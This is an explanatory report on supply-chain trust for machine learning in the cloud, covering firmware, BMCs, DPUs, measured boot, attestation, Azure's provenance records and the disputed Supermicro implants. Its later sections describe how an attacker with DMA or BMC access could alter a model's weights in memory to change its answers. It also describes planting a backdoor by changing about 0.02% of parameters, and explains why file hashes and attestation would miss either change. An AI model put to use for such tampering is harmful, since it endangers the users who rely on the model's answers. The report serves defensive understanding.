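# Hardware and software supply-chain trust for machine learning in the cloud

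## What a machine learning job in the cloud depends on

Many organisations train and run machine-learning models on computers owned by a cloud provider. The provider's customers, called tenants, reach these machines over a network and often share one with other tenants. Both provider and tenants depend on a supply chain, which is all the organisations and steps that design, build, deliver and update a component. The components range from processors to free software libraries, and a fault or hidden function in one of them can expose everything a tenant runs.

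Provenance and attestation are two kinds of evidence that help someone decide whether to trust a component. Provenance is evidence of where the component came from and how its makers produced it. Attestation is a signed statement, which another party can check, about a device, a running system or a build.

Suppose a company has trained a private language model and wants to serve it (use it to answer customers' queries). The company rents a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. Different attackers might want the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the customers' data, control over the answers, the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the job uses to reach other systems, or the computing time.

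### From the chip to the Python package

The DGX B200, an eight-GPU server from NVIDIA, has 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory, two Intel Xeon processors and two switch chips that carry data between the GPUs. Almost every part holds firmware, which is software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, from July 2026, has 25 entries in its component firmware tables. Eight companies besides NVIDIA appear there by name: Broadcom and Astera Labs for chips that carry signals between parts, Intel for network adapters, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia for drives, and Delta and LiteOn for power supplies. A single server need not contain parts from all eight. NVIDIA issues the update as one archive, and an operator who installs it relies largely on NVIDIA to vouch for the other companies' code.

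The first entry in those tables is for the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer in the server that lets operators manage the server remotely. The BMC has its own network port, and NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* explains how an operator can send new firmware through it. Whoever controls the BMC therefore has a route to much of the code beneath the operating system.

Traffic to the storage and management networks passes through two BlueField-3 cards, according to NVIDIA's *Core Components*. BlueField-3 is a data processing unit (DPU), a processor on a network card that handles networking, storage and security for a server. In NVIDIA's design, the cards run in a mode that makes them ordinary network adapters. Large cloud providers use cards in that position for far more. *The components of the Nitro System*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes cards that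 encrypt storage and network traffic, receive every management command and check the rest of the server's firmware at start-up. Annapurna Labs, a chip designer that Amazon bought in 2015, makes the hardware, and AWS engineers write the firmware.

AWS also writes the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into isolated virtual machines. The Nitro hypervisor has no networking code and no command shell, which limits what an intruder could do. AWS can replace the hypervisor and the control firmware on the cards while tenants' virtual machines keep running, so it can fix flaws quickly. The code beneath a job can therefore change mid-run with almost no sign that the tenant could notice.

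The tenant usually chooses the software that runs above the hypervisor. An operating system runs in the virtual machine, and NVIDIA's driver lets programs use the GPUs. Virtual machines that share a GPU also need a virtualisation driver. Containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs, can share a GPU on one machine through the ordinary driver. Cisco's setup guide for its C880A M8 GPU server has separate procedures for the BMC, the firmware, the operating system and the driver, so even the buyer of a finished product assembles its software from several sources. The serving program normally arrives in a container. The container also holds Python packages, perhaps PyTorch for the arithmetic and vLLM for handling queries, which are both open-source projects, and the many smaller packages they rely on. An engineer can install all of these packages with one command from a public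 index that anyone can upload to.

### What changes with the kind of rental

The company could instead have bought access to a model API, which would let it send queries to a model that the provider runs, or a whole server (called bare metal), which it would have to itself. The table shows who installs and updates each part in each case.

| Part | Usual maker | Model API | Virtual machine | Whole server |
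|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, GPUs, boards | Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, server builders | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| BMC and other device firmware | Server builders, part makers | Provider | Provider | Provider; at some providers the tenant too |
| DPU or similar card | NVIDIA or the provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Provider | Provider | None, or the tenant's own |
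| Operating system, GPU driver | Linux distributors, NVIDIA | Provider | Tenant | Tenant |
| Container and Python packages | Open-source projects, NVIDIA | Provider, except the tenant's client software | Tenant | Tenant |
| Model weights | Model developer | Provider | Tenant | Tenant |

A tenant who rents a whole server still depends on components the provider controls. Carne, writing on Oracle's cloud blog, explains that no Oracle code runs on the main processors of such a machine. But Oracle writes the BMC firmware, and all the tenant's network traffic passes through a separate Oracle computer that the tenant cannot see. At AWS, the Nitro card still controls the main board through a private connection to the BMC, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*.

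The two companies also handle firmware differently. Oracle lets bare-metal tenants modify it, then erases and reinstalls it before the next tenant arrives. AWS puts a chip on the board that stops the main processors from writing firmware. Oracle's method depends on the erasure reaching every chip that can store code, while AWS's depends on the chip blocking every way the main processors could write firmware.

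The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants exactly one accountable party for each component. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) makes the cloud or platform provider accountable for computing infrastructure, but the summary matrix marks every layer of rented infrastructure as both customer-owned and provider-managed. Knowing who must answer for a failure also does not let the tenant see what firmware is running.

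### Hashes, signatures and logs

Checking a component remotely requires a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration that a machine records before the code runs.

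A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single bit of the message has changed. A valid signature shows only that someone used the private key to sign the message, so a thief who has the key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

To know whose key it is, the checker needs a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. A second certificate identifies the owner of the key that signed the first, and this certificate chain continues until it reaches a key that the checker already holds and has decided to accept. In the July 2026 firmware for the DGX B200, NVIDIA delegates authority to Microsoft in a similar way. NVIDIA's platform key signs a 2023 Microsoft key, which Microsoft can use to change the server's list of signers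 whose start-up software may run.

A root of trust is the component that everyone must assume works correctly, because nothing beneath it checks it. Often it is a small program permanently built into a chip at the factory. In an AWS server, it sits in the main Nitro card. The card checks its own firmware first, then the BIOS (the firmware that starts the main processors) and the BMC, and only then releases the main processors from reset.

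A transparency log is a public record that accepts new entries but that nobody can silently alter. Its operator signs a hash computed over all the entries. Anyone who has kept an older signed hash can demand proof that the current log still contains the entries it covered. An entry shows that a piece of software was public at a certain time. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the main standard for security chips, points out that an entry does not show that anyone read the software. The log does stop an operator from quietly deploying a malicious build and hiding it afterwards, provided that customers refuse software that is missing from the log.

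### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In measured boot, every stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash to a security chip, usually a TPM (trusted platform module). The chip keeps a register that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend it, by this rule, in which H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end:

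new register = H(old register || H(component))

Take a boot with three components, firmware F, bootloader B and kernel K (the core of the operating system), and a register that starts at zero:

- R1 = H(0 || H(F))
- R2 = H(R1 || H(B))
- R3 = H(R2 || H(K))

If someone alters the bootloader, H(B) changes, so R2 changes. R3 also changes, even though the kernel is the same, because R3 is computed partly from R2. Loading the same components in another order also gives a different result.

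In a toy version with small numbers, each new register value is the last two digits of the sum of three times the old value and the component's number. With components numbered 12, 45 and 78, the register goes from 0 to 12, then 81, then 21. If the bootloader is numbered 46 instead of 45, the register goes to 12, 82 and 24. An attacker could bring this toy register back to 21 by using a kernel numbered 75, but nobody knows how to find such a compensating component with SHA-256. Zimmerman (2018), in *Virtual Trusted Platform Module for Shielded VMs*, can therefore describe a register value as fixing the entire sequence that produced it.

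Nobody can recover the list of components from the register's final value, so the machine also keeps a log of what it measured. A checker recomputes the value from the log, and a mismatch means the log has a false entry. UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists checking the log as one of the registers' two purposes. The other is to lock secrets, such as a disk key, so that the chip releases them only when the registers hold approved values.

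All of this depends on the first stage. If the code that takes the first measurement is malicious, it can report the hash of a clean component and run a different one.

Measured boot only records what happens during startup, while secure boot refuses to run any component that lacks an approved signature. Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview* describes a service that offers both. The service takes its known-good baseline from the virtual machine's own first boot, so it detects later changes but would pass a disk image that was malicious from the start. Its TPM is also virtual, implemented in software. Zimmerman acknowledged that when Google introduced this TPM in 2018, its contents sat unencrypted in the host computer's memory while the virtual machine ran. A tenant who depends on such a TPM also depends on the provider's host software.

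### Attestation

Measurements are of little use if they stay inside the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how another computer can judge them. It defines seven roles, three of which take part in the exchange itself. The attester, which in the example is the rented server, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy. The relying party decides what to do with the verifier's result. In the example, the relying party would be a key server that the company controls and that holds the key for decrypting the model's weights.

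1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The server signs its register values together with the nonce, using a private key that its security hardware protects, and returns them with the boot log.
3. The verifier follows the certificate chain from that key to the manufacturer. It checks that the nonce is the one it sent, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the known-good measurements for those components.
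4. The verifier signs a result, and the key server releases the key or refuses.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record the server's evidence while the software was clean, install something else, and send the recording whenever a verifier requested evidence. But a nonce proves only that the server signed after receiving it. As Birkholz and colleagues note, the measurements may be much older than the signature. A server that started three weeks ago can sign today's nonce over a three-week-old boot record, which may not show that the provider has since replaced the hypervisor. A nonce by itself also doesn't show which machine answered, so the verifier needs another reason to believe that the evidence comes from the server that will receive the key, and not from a clean machine elsewhere.

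What the tenant learns depends on who supplies the reference values and who runs the verifier. If the provider does both, the tenant learns only that the server passed the provider's own check.

### Four questions about a component

People use the word "trusted" for at least four different properties, and often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

The job depends on its components being genuine, but a chip may be a counterfeit with a real maker's name on it. A key that the maker certified in the factory is good evidence that the chip is genuine, as long as nobody has copied the key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the factory's handling of keys can forge evidence.

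Hashes, signatures and reference values work well for checking that code is unaltered. They show that it is, bit for bit, what somebody approved.

A matching hash gives almost no help in showing whether a component is free of flaws. NVIDIA's July 2026 update fixed a memory leak in the BMC firmware, and a server running the earlier version could have passed every check of origin and integrity despite the leak. AWS makes the same distinction about its start-up code, which must be correct as well as unmodified, and has used formal methods (mathematical proof about programs) to check it. Few components are checked this way, and for most the evidence is testing, audits and a record of prompt repairs.

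A machine learning job in the cloud depends on the honesty of those who make its hardware and software, because a maker can sign a backdoor with its own valid key, willingly or under orders. The Trusted Computing Group considers a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy compromised software, and concludes that an unexplained hash would then be meaningless. Published code, outside audits and transparency logs make a backdoor more likely to be discovered. Hardware is harder to check, because a customer cannot read a chip the way an auditor reads source code.

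### Who might attack, and what they could reach

| Adversary | Way in | What the adversary could take or change |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile supplier | Hidden function in a chip, firmware or package; copied factory keys | Whatever the component handles, up to weights, data, outputs and credentials |
| Provider insider | Administrator access, BMCs, update systems | Weights, data and credentials in unprotected memory; outputs; computing time |
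| Fellow tenant, present or previous | Flaw in a shared hypervisor, driver, GPU or network; firmware left behind | Other tenants' weights, data and credentials; wrong outputs; interrupted jobs |
| Thief of release credentials | Malicious version under a respected maker's name | Credentials within the program's reach, then weights and data; computing time |
| Person with physical access | Instruments on memory or wiring; substituted parts | Encryption and attestation keys, memory contents, the machine itself |

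Tenants who rent a whole server can still be at risk from other tenants. In January 2019, as Carne recounts, the security firm Eclypsium altered the BMC firmware of a bare-metal server it had rented from another cloud company, returned the server, and later received it again with the alteration intact. Any customer in between would have been exposed. According to its *Secure Compute*, Oracle now reinstalls firmware between tenants on every type of machine it rents out. Tenants with full control of separate machines can still share a network, and Oracle calls InfiniBand, the fast network that joins GPU servers, notoriously difficult to secure under those conditions.

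Cloud providers guard against insiders mostly by removing their means of access. AWS (2026) states that its Nitro hosts have no mechanism for any person or system to log in or to read the memory of tenants' virtual machines. The design supports this claim, but tenants cannot test it from inside a virtual machine, and AWS can still replace the hypervisor.

An attacker who steals a package's release credentials needs no access to the cloud, because the tenant installs the malicious version, which may carry a valid signature. Build provenance, a signed record of the source, builder and settings that produced a package, makes some of these thefts easier to spot. The SLSA framework grades how well a project protects such records.

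A confidential virtual machine gives more protection against an insider. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and isolates it from the hypervisor. This shrinks the trusted computing base, which is everything that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The base no longer includes the provider's host software, but it still includes the processor's maker and, once the weights move to a GPU, the GPU's maker. That is why NVIDIA's GPUs can produce their own attestations. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a malicious host may still infer or influence what happens inside the virtual machine through side channels, which are small leaks such as timing. A person with physical access can also attack the hardware that encrypts the memory and signs the evidence.

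## Microsoft Azure's records of where its servers came from

Encrypted memory protects a tenant only if the processor that encrypts it is genuine, and tenants can't inspect the processor. The provider can verify this more easily because it buys the servers and can require suppliers to document the parts. Microsoft has described how it does this for Azure in several accounts since 2023.

### From the chip factory to the data centre

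The clearest step-by-step account, dated 29 August 2023 and revised by Microsoft in June 2025, describes Project Odyssey, which uses a server's security chips to trace the server's path from factory to data centre. Some of these chips are TPMs, which store the measurements from a measured boot, and others are Cerberus chips, which Microsoft designed. According to Microsoft's *Project Cerberus*, each Cerberus chip has a unique identity and a certificate chain that ends at a Microsoft certificate authority. Cerberus also checks the firmware of the host, the BMC and peripherals such as network cards against a manifest of authorised versions.

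Microsoft describes this sequence:

1. At the silicon factory, the maker extracts an identity for each security chip, so that Microsoft can later recognise that chip.
2. The supplier signs a manifest of these identities and uploads it to Microsoft's provenance database.
3. A separate service, Azure confidential ledger, protects the database. The ledger accepts new entries but lets nobody change old ones, and Microsoft runs checks against it at different times.
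4. Factories assemble the devices into components, then blades (the server units in a rack), then racks, and can check the identities at each stage. Lenovo, one of the suppliers, does so in its own factories and adds identifying data.
5. When the racks reach a data centre, Microsoft checks them for tampering in transit.
6. Before a server joins the fleet and takes customers' work, it goes through attestation, and Microsoft can check its identity again.
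7. Servers repeat the attestation periodically, so that Microsoft can detect a swapped blade or motherboard and remove the server for investigation.

The ledger runs inside hardware-protected memory, so even Azure's most privileged administrators should not be able to rewrite it unnoticed. But if a dishonest supplier lists a bad device in its manifest, the ledger will preserve that entry too. Microsoft also controls who can read the ledger, so outsiders cannot search it for suspicious entries as they could with a public transparency log.

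The records protect tenants only if Microsoft acts on a failed check. The Trusted Computing Group points out that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs results that nobody reads. It also warns that one false alarm can lead an operator to reject hardware worth millions, and that a machine-learning supercomputer with hundreds of racks has almost no slack. An operator whose checks often raise false alarms therefore has a strong financial reason to override them.

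### Caliptra and the current system

Microsoft's *Securing Hardware and Firmware Supply Chains* (2024) describes a system called Hardware Key Management Services (HKMS). At each stage of manufacture, HKMS collects certificate signing requests, each containing a device's public key for an authority to certify. HKMS checks the hardware bill of materials (the list of parts the hardware should contain) and the manufacturing records before signing the certificate that marks the device as fit for Azure. It can later renew or revoke the device's identity, and it keeps its records in an Azure confidential ledger.

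The keys come from Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that Microsoft developed with AMD, Google and NVIDIA. Unlike Cerberus, which is a separate chip, Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, according to the version 2.0 specification from the open-hardware group CHIPS Alliance (2025). Caliptra is meant for processors, GPUs and network cards, and version 2.0 extends it to BMCs, drives and power supplies. Microsoft and Google have committed to using it in the chips they design for their own clouds, and AMD in its server chips. The CHIPS Alliance released the hardware code for version 2.1 in October 2025.

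Caliptra's design is open, so outsiders can look for flaws in it. NCC Group (2023), a security firm commissioned by Microsoft, reviewed Caliptra's permanent start-up code and its firmware. But the specification doesn't cover how a chip factory turns the design into silicon. Someone reading the source code cannot tell whether a particular chip contains the published circuit.

In 2024 Microsoft expected the first products with Caliptra in 2025, so older servers must rely on Cerberus and TPMs. Microsoft's current documentation still describes Cerberus sending measurements to a Host Attestation Service, which decides whether a machine may join the fleet. According to a 2025 Microsoft overview, a controller called Azure Boost admits only systems with an approved security configuration, and a BMC design called Hydra has a root of trust that authenticates and measures the BMC's firmware. *Azure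 Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists another Microsoft chip for all new Azure servers, the Azure Integrated HSM, which protects encryption keys.

### How a chip derives a key from its firmware

Caliptra derives its keys by a method called DICE, after the Device Identifier Composition Engine that carries it out. In Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), each chip holds a unique secret that only this engine can read. When the chip starts, four things happen:

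1. The engine hashes the first firmware that will run.
2. It combines the hash with the secret through a one-way function. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. The hardware blocks access to the secret, and the engine erases any remaining copies from memory.
4. The engine passes the CDI to the firmware and starts it.

With S for the secret, F for the firmware and H for a hash function, the simpler of two suggested formulas is:

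CDI = H(S || H(F))

The other is HMAC(S, H(F)), a keyed hash that protects the secret better.

The chip then uses the CDI to generate a private key. The same chip with the same firmware always generates the same key. Changing a single bit of F changes H(F), and with it the CDI and the key. The altered firmware cannot compute the old key because it would need S, which the hardware locked before the firmware started, and nobody can feasibly derive S from the CDI. A verifier that checks for a signature from the old key will therefore reject one from the altered firmware.

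A legitimate update also changes the key, so Caliptra provides a chain of certificates that lets the verifier recognise the new one. A permanent identity key, which depends on the secret but not on the firmware, certifies a second identity key. That key certifies the firmware's key, in a certificate that contains the firmware's hash. The verifier follows the chain to the chip's maker and compares the hash with a reference value. If altered firmware got past Caliptra's signature check, it would receive a valid certificate, but the hash would not match the reference value.

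DICE cannot reveal a change to the engine itself, because the engine does not measure its own code. It also fails if an attacker learns the chip's secret, which the manufacturer may know, depending on how the factory sets up the chip. According to the CHIPS Alliance, an attacker could also replace the chip's certificate signing request with their own at the factory. The manufacturer would then certify the attacker's key as belonging to a genuine device. Caliptra 2.0 adds integrity protection for these requests.

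Caliptra also offers some protection against theft of the secret before delivery. The new owner can have the chip permanently store up to 32 bytes of fresh random data, which Caliptra uses when it derives the second identity key. A thief who copied the secret at the factory cannot derive that key. But when the owner first registers the key, it needs other evidence that it is dealing with the real chip, because the thief could imitate the chip until then.

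### A substituted network card

Suppose a server leaves the factory with network card A, and someone swaps it for card B in transit. Assume that genuine cards have Caliptra identities and that the supplier listed card A for this server.

If card B is a counterfeit, it fails the certificate check because it has no key certified by the real maker. If it is a genuine card of the same model, its certificate is valid and its firmware may match the reference value. But its public key does not match the bill of materials, which lists card A's key for this server. An honest repair would cause the same mismatch, so Microsoft also has to record replacements.

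Whether Microsoft detects a swapped card depends on how strictly it ties each card to one server. If it checks only that a card is on a list of approved devices, it will miss card B if that card was listed for another server. Microsoft's 2023 account mentions swapped blades and motherboards, but not swapped cards. If a card has no identity of its own, Cerberus can still compare its firmware with the manifest, but a substitute with the approved firmware would pass.

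If nobody swapped the card but its maker built in a circuit that secretly copies traffic, every record would still match, because the maker certified the card's key, the supplier listed the card truthfully, and the firmware is the approved version. Caliptra would not detect the circuit either, because it measures firmware and configuration, not the circuits around it. Chinese authorities raised a suspicion of this kind about NVIDIA's H20 chip in 2025, and NVIDIA denied it.

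A backdoor in the card's firmware would be somewhat easier to find. In 2023 Microsoft and Google set up a review scheme called OCP SAFE with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Approved security firms review a device's code and design, then sign a short report listing the firmware's hashes and any remaining problems. The strictest of the three review levels assumes an attacker with ample money and a sophisticated laboratory.

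An operator can refuse any firmware that has no such report. This also helps if someone steals the maker's signing key, because the thief's firmware would have a valid signature but no matching report. Reviewers can still miss a well-hidden flaw.

### The disputed Supermicro implants

In the Bloomberg Businessweek article *The Big Hack*, Robertson and Riley (2018) reported that China had used a tiny chip to infiltrate American companies. The chips were allegedly on motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian server maker. According to Fox Business' *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers*, the article cited 17 unnamed intelligence and corporate sources. The article alleged that Chinese operatives had bribed or bluffed officials at subcontracting factories into changing the board design, and that Apple and Amazon had found the chips in their servers. According to a passage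 quoted in Mother Jones' *Chinese Military at Center of Massive US Server Hack* (2018), the implants altered instructions as they crossed the board to the main processor.

The companies denied Bloomberg's story in unusually direct terms. In AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, Amazon's security chief wrote that the company had never found malicious chips in Supermicro boards. Amazon had commissioned one outside security assessment before buying Elemental, whose servers had allegedly contained the chips, and the assessment reported no modified hardware. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the story "100 percent a lie". Supermicro (2021) cites the US secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, who both said they had no evidence for the story.

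Supermicro hired an investigations firm, Nardello & Co, which found no evidence for Bloomberg's article either, according to DCD's *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story*. Bloomberg did not retract the article, and in February 2021 it published a second one with wider allegations, including that the US Department of Defense had found thousands of its servers sending data to China in 2010 because of chips on Supermicro boards. A security executive told Bloomberg that the US Air Force had briefed him about a chip that was part of the board's design, not added later. Supermicro rejected the new article too, and the National Security Agency said it could not confirm the incident.

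The public evidence for the implants is weak. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, considered such an attack plausible but did not believe the report. He argued that a photograph of the chip would already have appeared if someone had planted it on a large scale, and that there are easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, noted that none of the alleged chips had turned up in public. The 2018 account is more likely wrong than right, because an operation on the alleged scale should have left chips that someone could show, although denials cannot rule out an operation against a few boards.

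The technique does work, however. *PA-Boot* (2022), a paper on secure boot, describes a proof of concept for the Bloomberg attack in which a device between a flash chip and the BMC alters bits of firmware as they pass.

Records like Azure's would probably not have revealed an implanted chip. The implant needs no identity key and would not appear in any manifest, and the genuine security chips on the same board would still match their records. If the operatives had changed the design at the factory, the supplier would have recorded the altered boards as its normal product.

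Measurements might have revealed what the implant did, depending on where the hashing took place. *PA-Boot* describes an attack in which a separate security chip could read clean firmware from the flash chip while the BMC received an altered version. The CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that a reasonably skilled attacker can defeat separate security chips this way. If Caliptra were inside the BMC chip, it would hash the firmware that the BMC received, and the hash would not match the expected value. But the implant in the Bloomberg article allegedly changed instructions between the board's memory and the processor, and it could have done so after the server had recorded a clean hash.

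To find the chip itself, someone would have to inspect the board or measure it electrically. *PDNPulse* (2022) uses electrical measurements to look for anomalies in the network that delivers power across the board. The records would be more useful after someone had found an altered board, because investigators could use the manifests to look for others from the same supplier.

### What a tenant can check

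The Trusted Computing Group divides a cloud verifier's policy into hardware and software parts. Both suit the operator, which controls the suppliers and software installation, but customers see little of either process. The last question in the table is not on the group's list.

| Half | Question | What an Azure tenant can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Did an approved company make the device? | Checkable against the maker's certificate authority, if Microsoft passes on the device's certificate |
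| Hardware | Did the device pass through the supply chain as expected? | Microsoft's word; it controls access to the manifests and ledger |
| Hardware | Is the device in the expected data centre? | Microsoft's word |
| Software | Is it running the exact version intended for it? | Checkable against the maker's reference values, if Microsoft passes on the signed hashes |
| Software | Did the code come from an approved source? | Mostly Microsoft's word, unless it publishes the code or a log |
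| Software | Has an outsider reviewed the code? | Checkable in the published OCP SAFE reports, where they exist |

Microsoft's 2024 post explains how a user could combine these checks. The user obtains a signed list of the firmware hashes in a device, compares them with the maker's reference values, and then looks for the same hashes in the OCP SAFE reports. A match would show that a named firm reviewed that firmware, but not which factories and warehouses the device passed through.

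Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* (2026) states that customers and regulators can cryptographically validate that approved hardware, firmware and configurations are in place. The statement is about the Azure Integrated HSM, for which Microsoft has published the firmware and an OCP SAFE report. This validation does not give tenants access to the manufacturing records of the rest of the server.

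The Trusted Computing Group sees an advantage in having one company make a device and another operate it, because the two would have to collude to deceive a customer. Azure is losing some of that separation. Microsoft now designs a main processor (Cobalt), an AI accelerator (Maia) and a DPU, as well as the HSM. It vouches for these chips, keeps their records and decides whether they may join the fleet. A tenant can then learn from a serial number only that its work runs on the machine Microsoft promised, and only if Microsoft reports the number accurately. An NVIDIA GPU in an Azure server still has a certificate from another company, so forging its evidence would take NVIDIA's help, a stolen signing key or a key extracted from a genuine GPU.

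## Changing a model's weights through server management hardware

Records like Azure's can show that a server contains the right parts, but an attacker who takes control of a genuine part can still use it against the tenant. In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium demonstrated this on an NVIDIA computing platform. Its researchers changed an AI model's weights in the memory of the machine running it, which changed the model's answers.

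Scripps News carried CNN's report of the work. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user would notice nothing.

The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach the server's DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA replied that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effect depends on how operators configure them. The seriousness of the problem depends largely on how many operators leave the protections off, and neither company told CNN that number.

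CNN's report does not name the model or give the two probabilities for Taiwan, so it is hard to judge how precisely the researchers controlled the answers or whether the model still behaved normally on other subjects. Eclypsium also sells hardware and firmware checks to AI cloud companies, so it gains from concern about such attacks. But two independent experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. One, the hardware security instructor Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as earlier ones that used direct memory access.

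*Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a 2026 CanSecWest talk by Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium, provides separate evidence that the route through the DPU works. They described a way past secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, used it to build a bootkit (malicious code that runs as a device starts), and then attacked the host server's memory from the card.

### How a network card can write to memory

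A server would waste much of its processors' time if they had to copy every piece of network data themselves. Devices therefore use direct memory access (DMA):

1. The driver sets aside a buffer in the server's memory and gives its address to the network card.
2. The card writes incoming data straight to that address.
3. The card signals to the processor that the data is ready.

These steps do not confine the card to its buffer. Malicious firmware on the card could request any other address, and without further protection the server would carry out the request.

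Any network card that uses DMA poses this risk. A DPU is more useful to an attacker because it is a complete computer, with its own processor cores and operating system, so it can run a program that searches the host's memory for a model. NVIDIA's security software, DOCA Argus, runs on BlueField cards and analyses the memory of workloads to detect threats. NVIDIA presents the card's isolation from the host as an advantage because the software can keep monitoring a compromised host. The same isolation also stops the host's software from seeing what a compromised card is doing.

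The main defence is the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit that checks devices' requests for memory. The operating system or hypervisor sets up a table for each device, listing the pages (blocks of memory, typically 4 kilobytes each) that the device may use. The IOMMU looks up the address of each request in that device's table. If an entry permits the access, the IOMMU translates the address into a physical location in memory. Otherwise it blocks the request and reports an error.

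Suppose a model's 7 billion two-byte weights fill 14 gigabytes of memory and the network card's buffer fills 16 pages. If the card's table lists only those 16 pages, no address the card can use maps to the weights, whatever its firmware does.

Some operators remove this protection by turning the IOMMU off or letting every request through, because translation can slow traffic and complicate direct transfers between network cards and GPUs. Even when the IOMMU is restricting access, the card can alter anything that legitimately passes through its buffer. If the server fetches the weights from network storage, a hostile card could change them unless the server checks them after they arrive.

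A tenant who rents a whole server can usually configure the IOMMU through the operating system, if the server's firmware has it enabled. A tenant who rents a virtual machine depends on the provider's hypervisor to configure it. A confidential virtual machine gives stronger protection, because devices that the tenant has not accepted cannot access its private memory.

### Why the weight file still passes its check

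A serving program normally reads the weights from a file into the server's memory and then copies them to the GPUs. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a signature on the file, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The check confirms that the file matches the one its developer published. But an attacker can change the copy in memory without changing the file, so the tenant won't detect the change by repeating the check.

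A toy model shows the effect. It chooses between "go to hospital" and "stay at home" by computing a score for hospital and turning it into a probability:

- score = (first weight × first input) + (second weight × second input)
- probability of "hospital" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

With inputs of 1 and 2 and weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the score is 2 and the model recommends hospital with a probability of 88%. If someone changes the second weight in memory from 0.5 to −1.5, the score becomes −2 and the probability falls to 12%. The file on disk still contains 0.5, so its hash is unchanged.

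In a real model, the attacker has to find out which of billions of weights to change. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can work this out beforehand on another computer. If the weights are private, an attacker with access to the server's memory could copy them first, which would also be theft.

An attacker may need to change only a small fraction of a model's weights. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. The researchers modified copies of models and did not use a DPU. In a model with 7 billion weights, 0.02% is 1.4 million numbers, or 2.8 megabytes, which a modern network card could write in well under a second. DMA also gives an attacker much finer control than one GPU tenant has when causing single-bit errors in another's memory.

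Attestation based on measured boot would not detect the change either, because the TPM's registers stay the same when someone overwrites data in memory after start-up.

A tenant could hash the weights in memory at intervals, which would detect a change still present at the next check. But the checking program runs on the same server, so an attacker who can write to memory might alter it too. Test questions with known answers would catch crude damage but would probably miss a change that affected only questions about Taiwan, unless a test covered that topic. Reloading the weights from a verified file would restore the model, but the attacker could change it again.

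### What a BMC can do

HD Moore described the powers of the baseboard management controller (BMC) at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) explains that one login can give an intruder the server's keyboard, screen, power switch and serial console, along with the means to update firmware and start the server from a disk image they choose. The BMC has its own processor, memory and operating system. It starts when someone plugs the server in, before the main processors do, and keeps running when they are off. Security software on the host does not run on the BMC.

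Starting the server from another disk would interrupt a tenant's job, so the tenant might notice. Some BMCs can read and write a running host's memory. HPE's iLO 4 has a 16-megabyte window onto that memory, and in 2019 researchers used it to recover keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. Moore found this access harder to obtain on Supermicro boards, where it requires restarting the host. An IOMMU can block the access, but if a hypervisor has given devices access to a virtual machine's memory, the BMC may be able to use that access.

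Attackers can also attack a BMC from inside the server. The BMC queries the network cards, power supplies and other parts for descriptions of the hardware, and Moore found that the management connection does not authenticate their replies. A counterfeit part could send a malformed reply that exploits a flaw in the BMC's software. Device keys like those in Azure's records would help only if something checked them before the BMC processed the reply.

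Thousands of servers in a GPU cloud can share a management network (InfoQ, 2026), so one compromised BMC may offer a route to many others. Providers therefore depend heavily on BMC login checks, which have a poor record.

NVIDIA's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package and wrote working exploits for nine of them. Attackers have used another flaw, CVE-2024-54085, against real servers. It is in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to server makers, and it lets a remote attacker log in to Redfish, a web interface for managing servers, without valid credentials. According to Cyber Security News, Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. On 25 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list.

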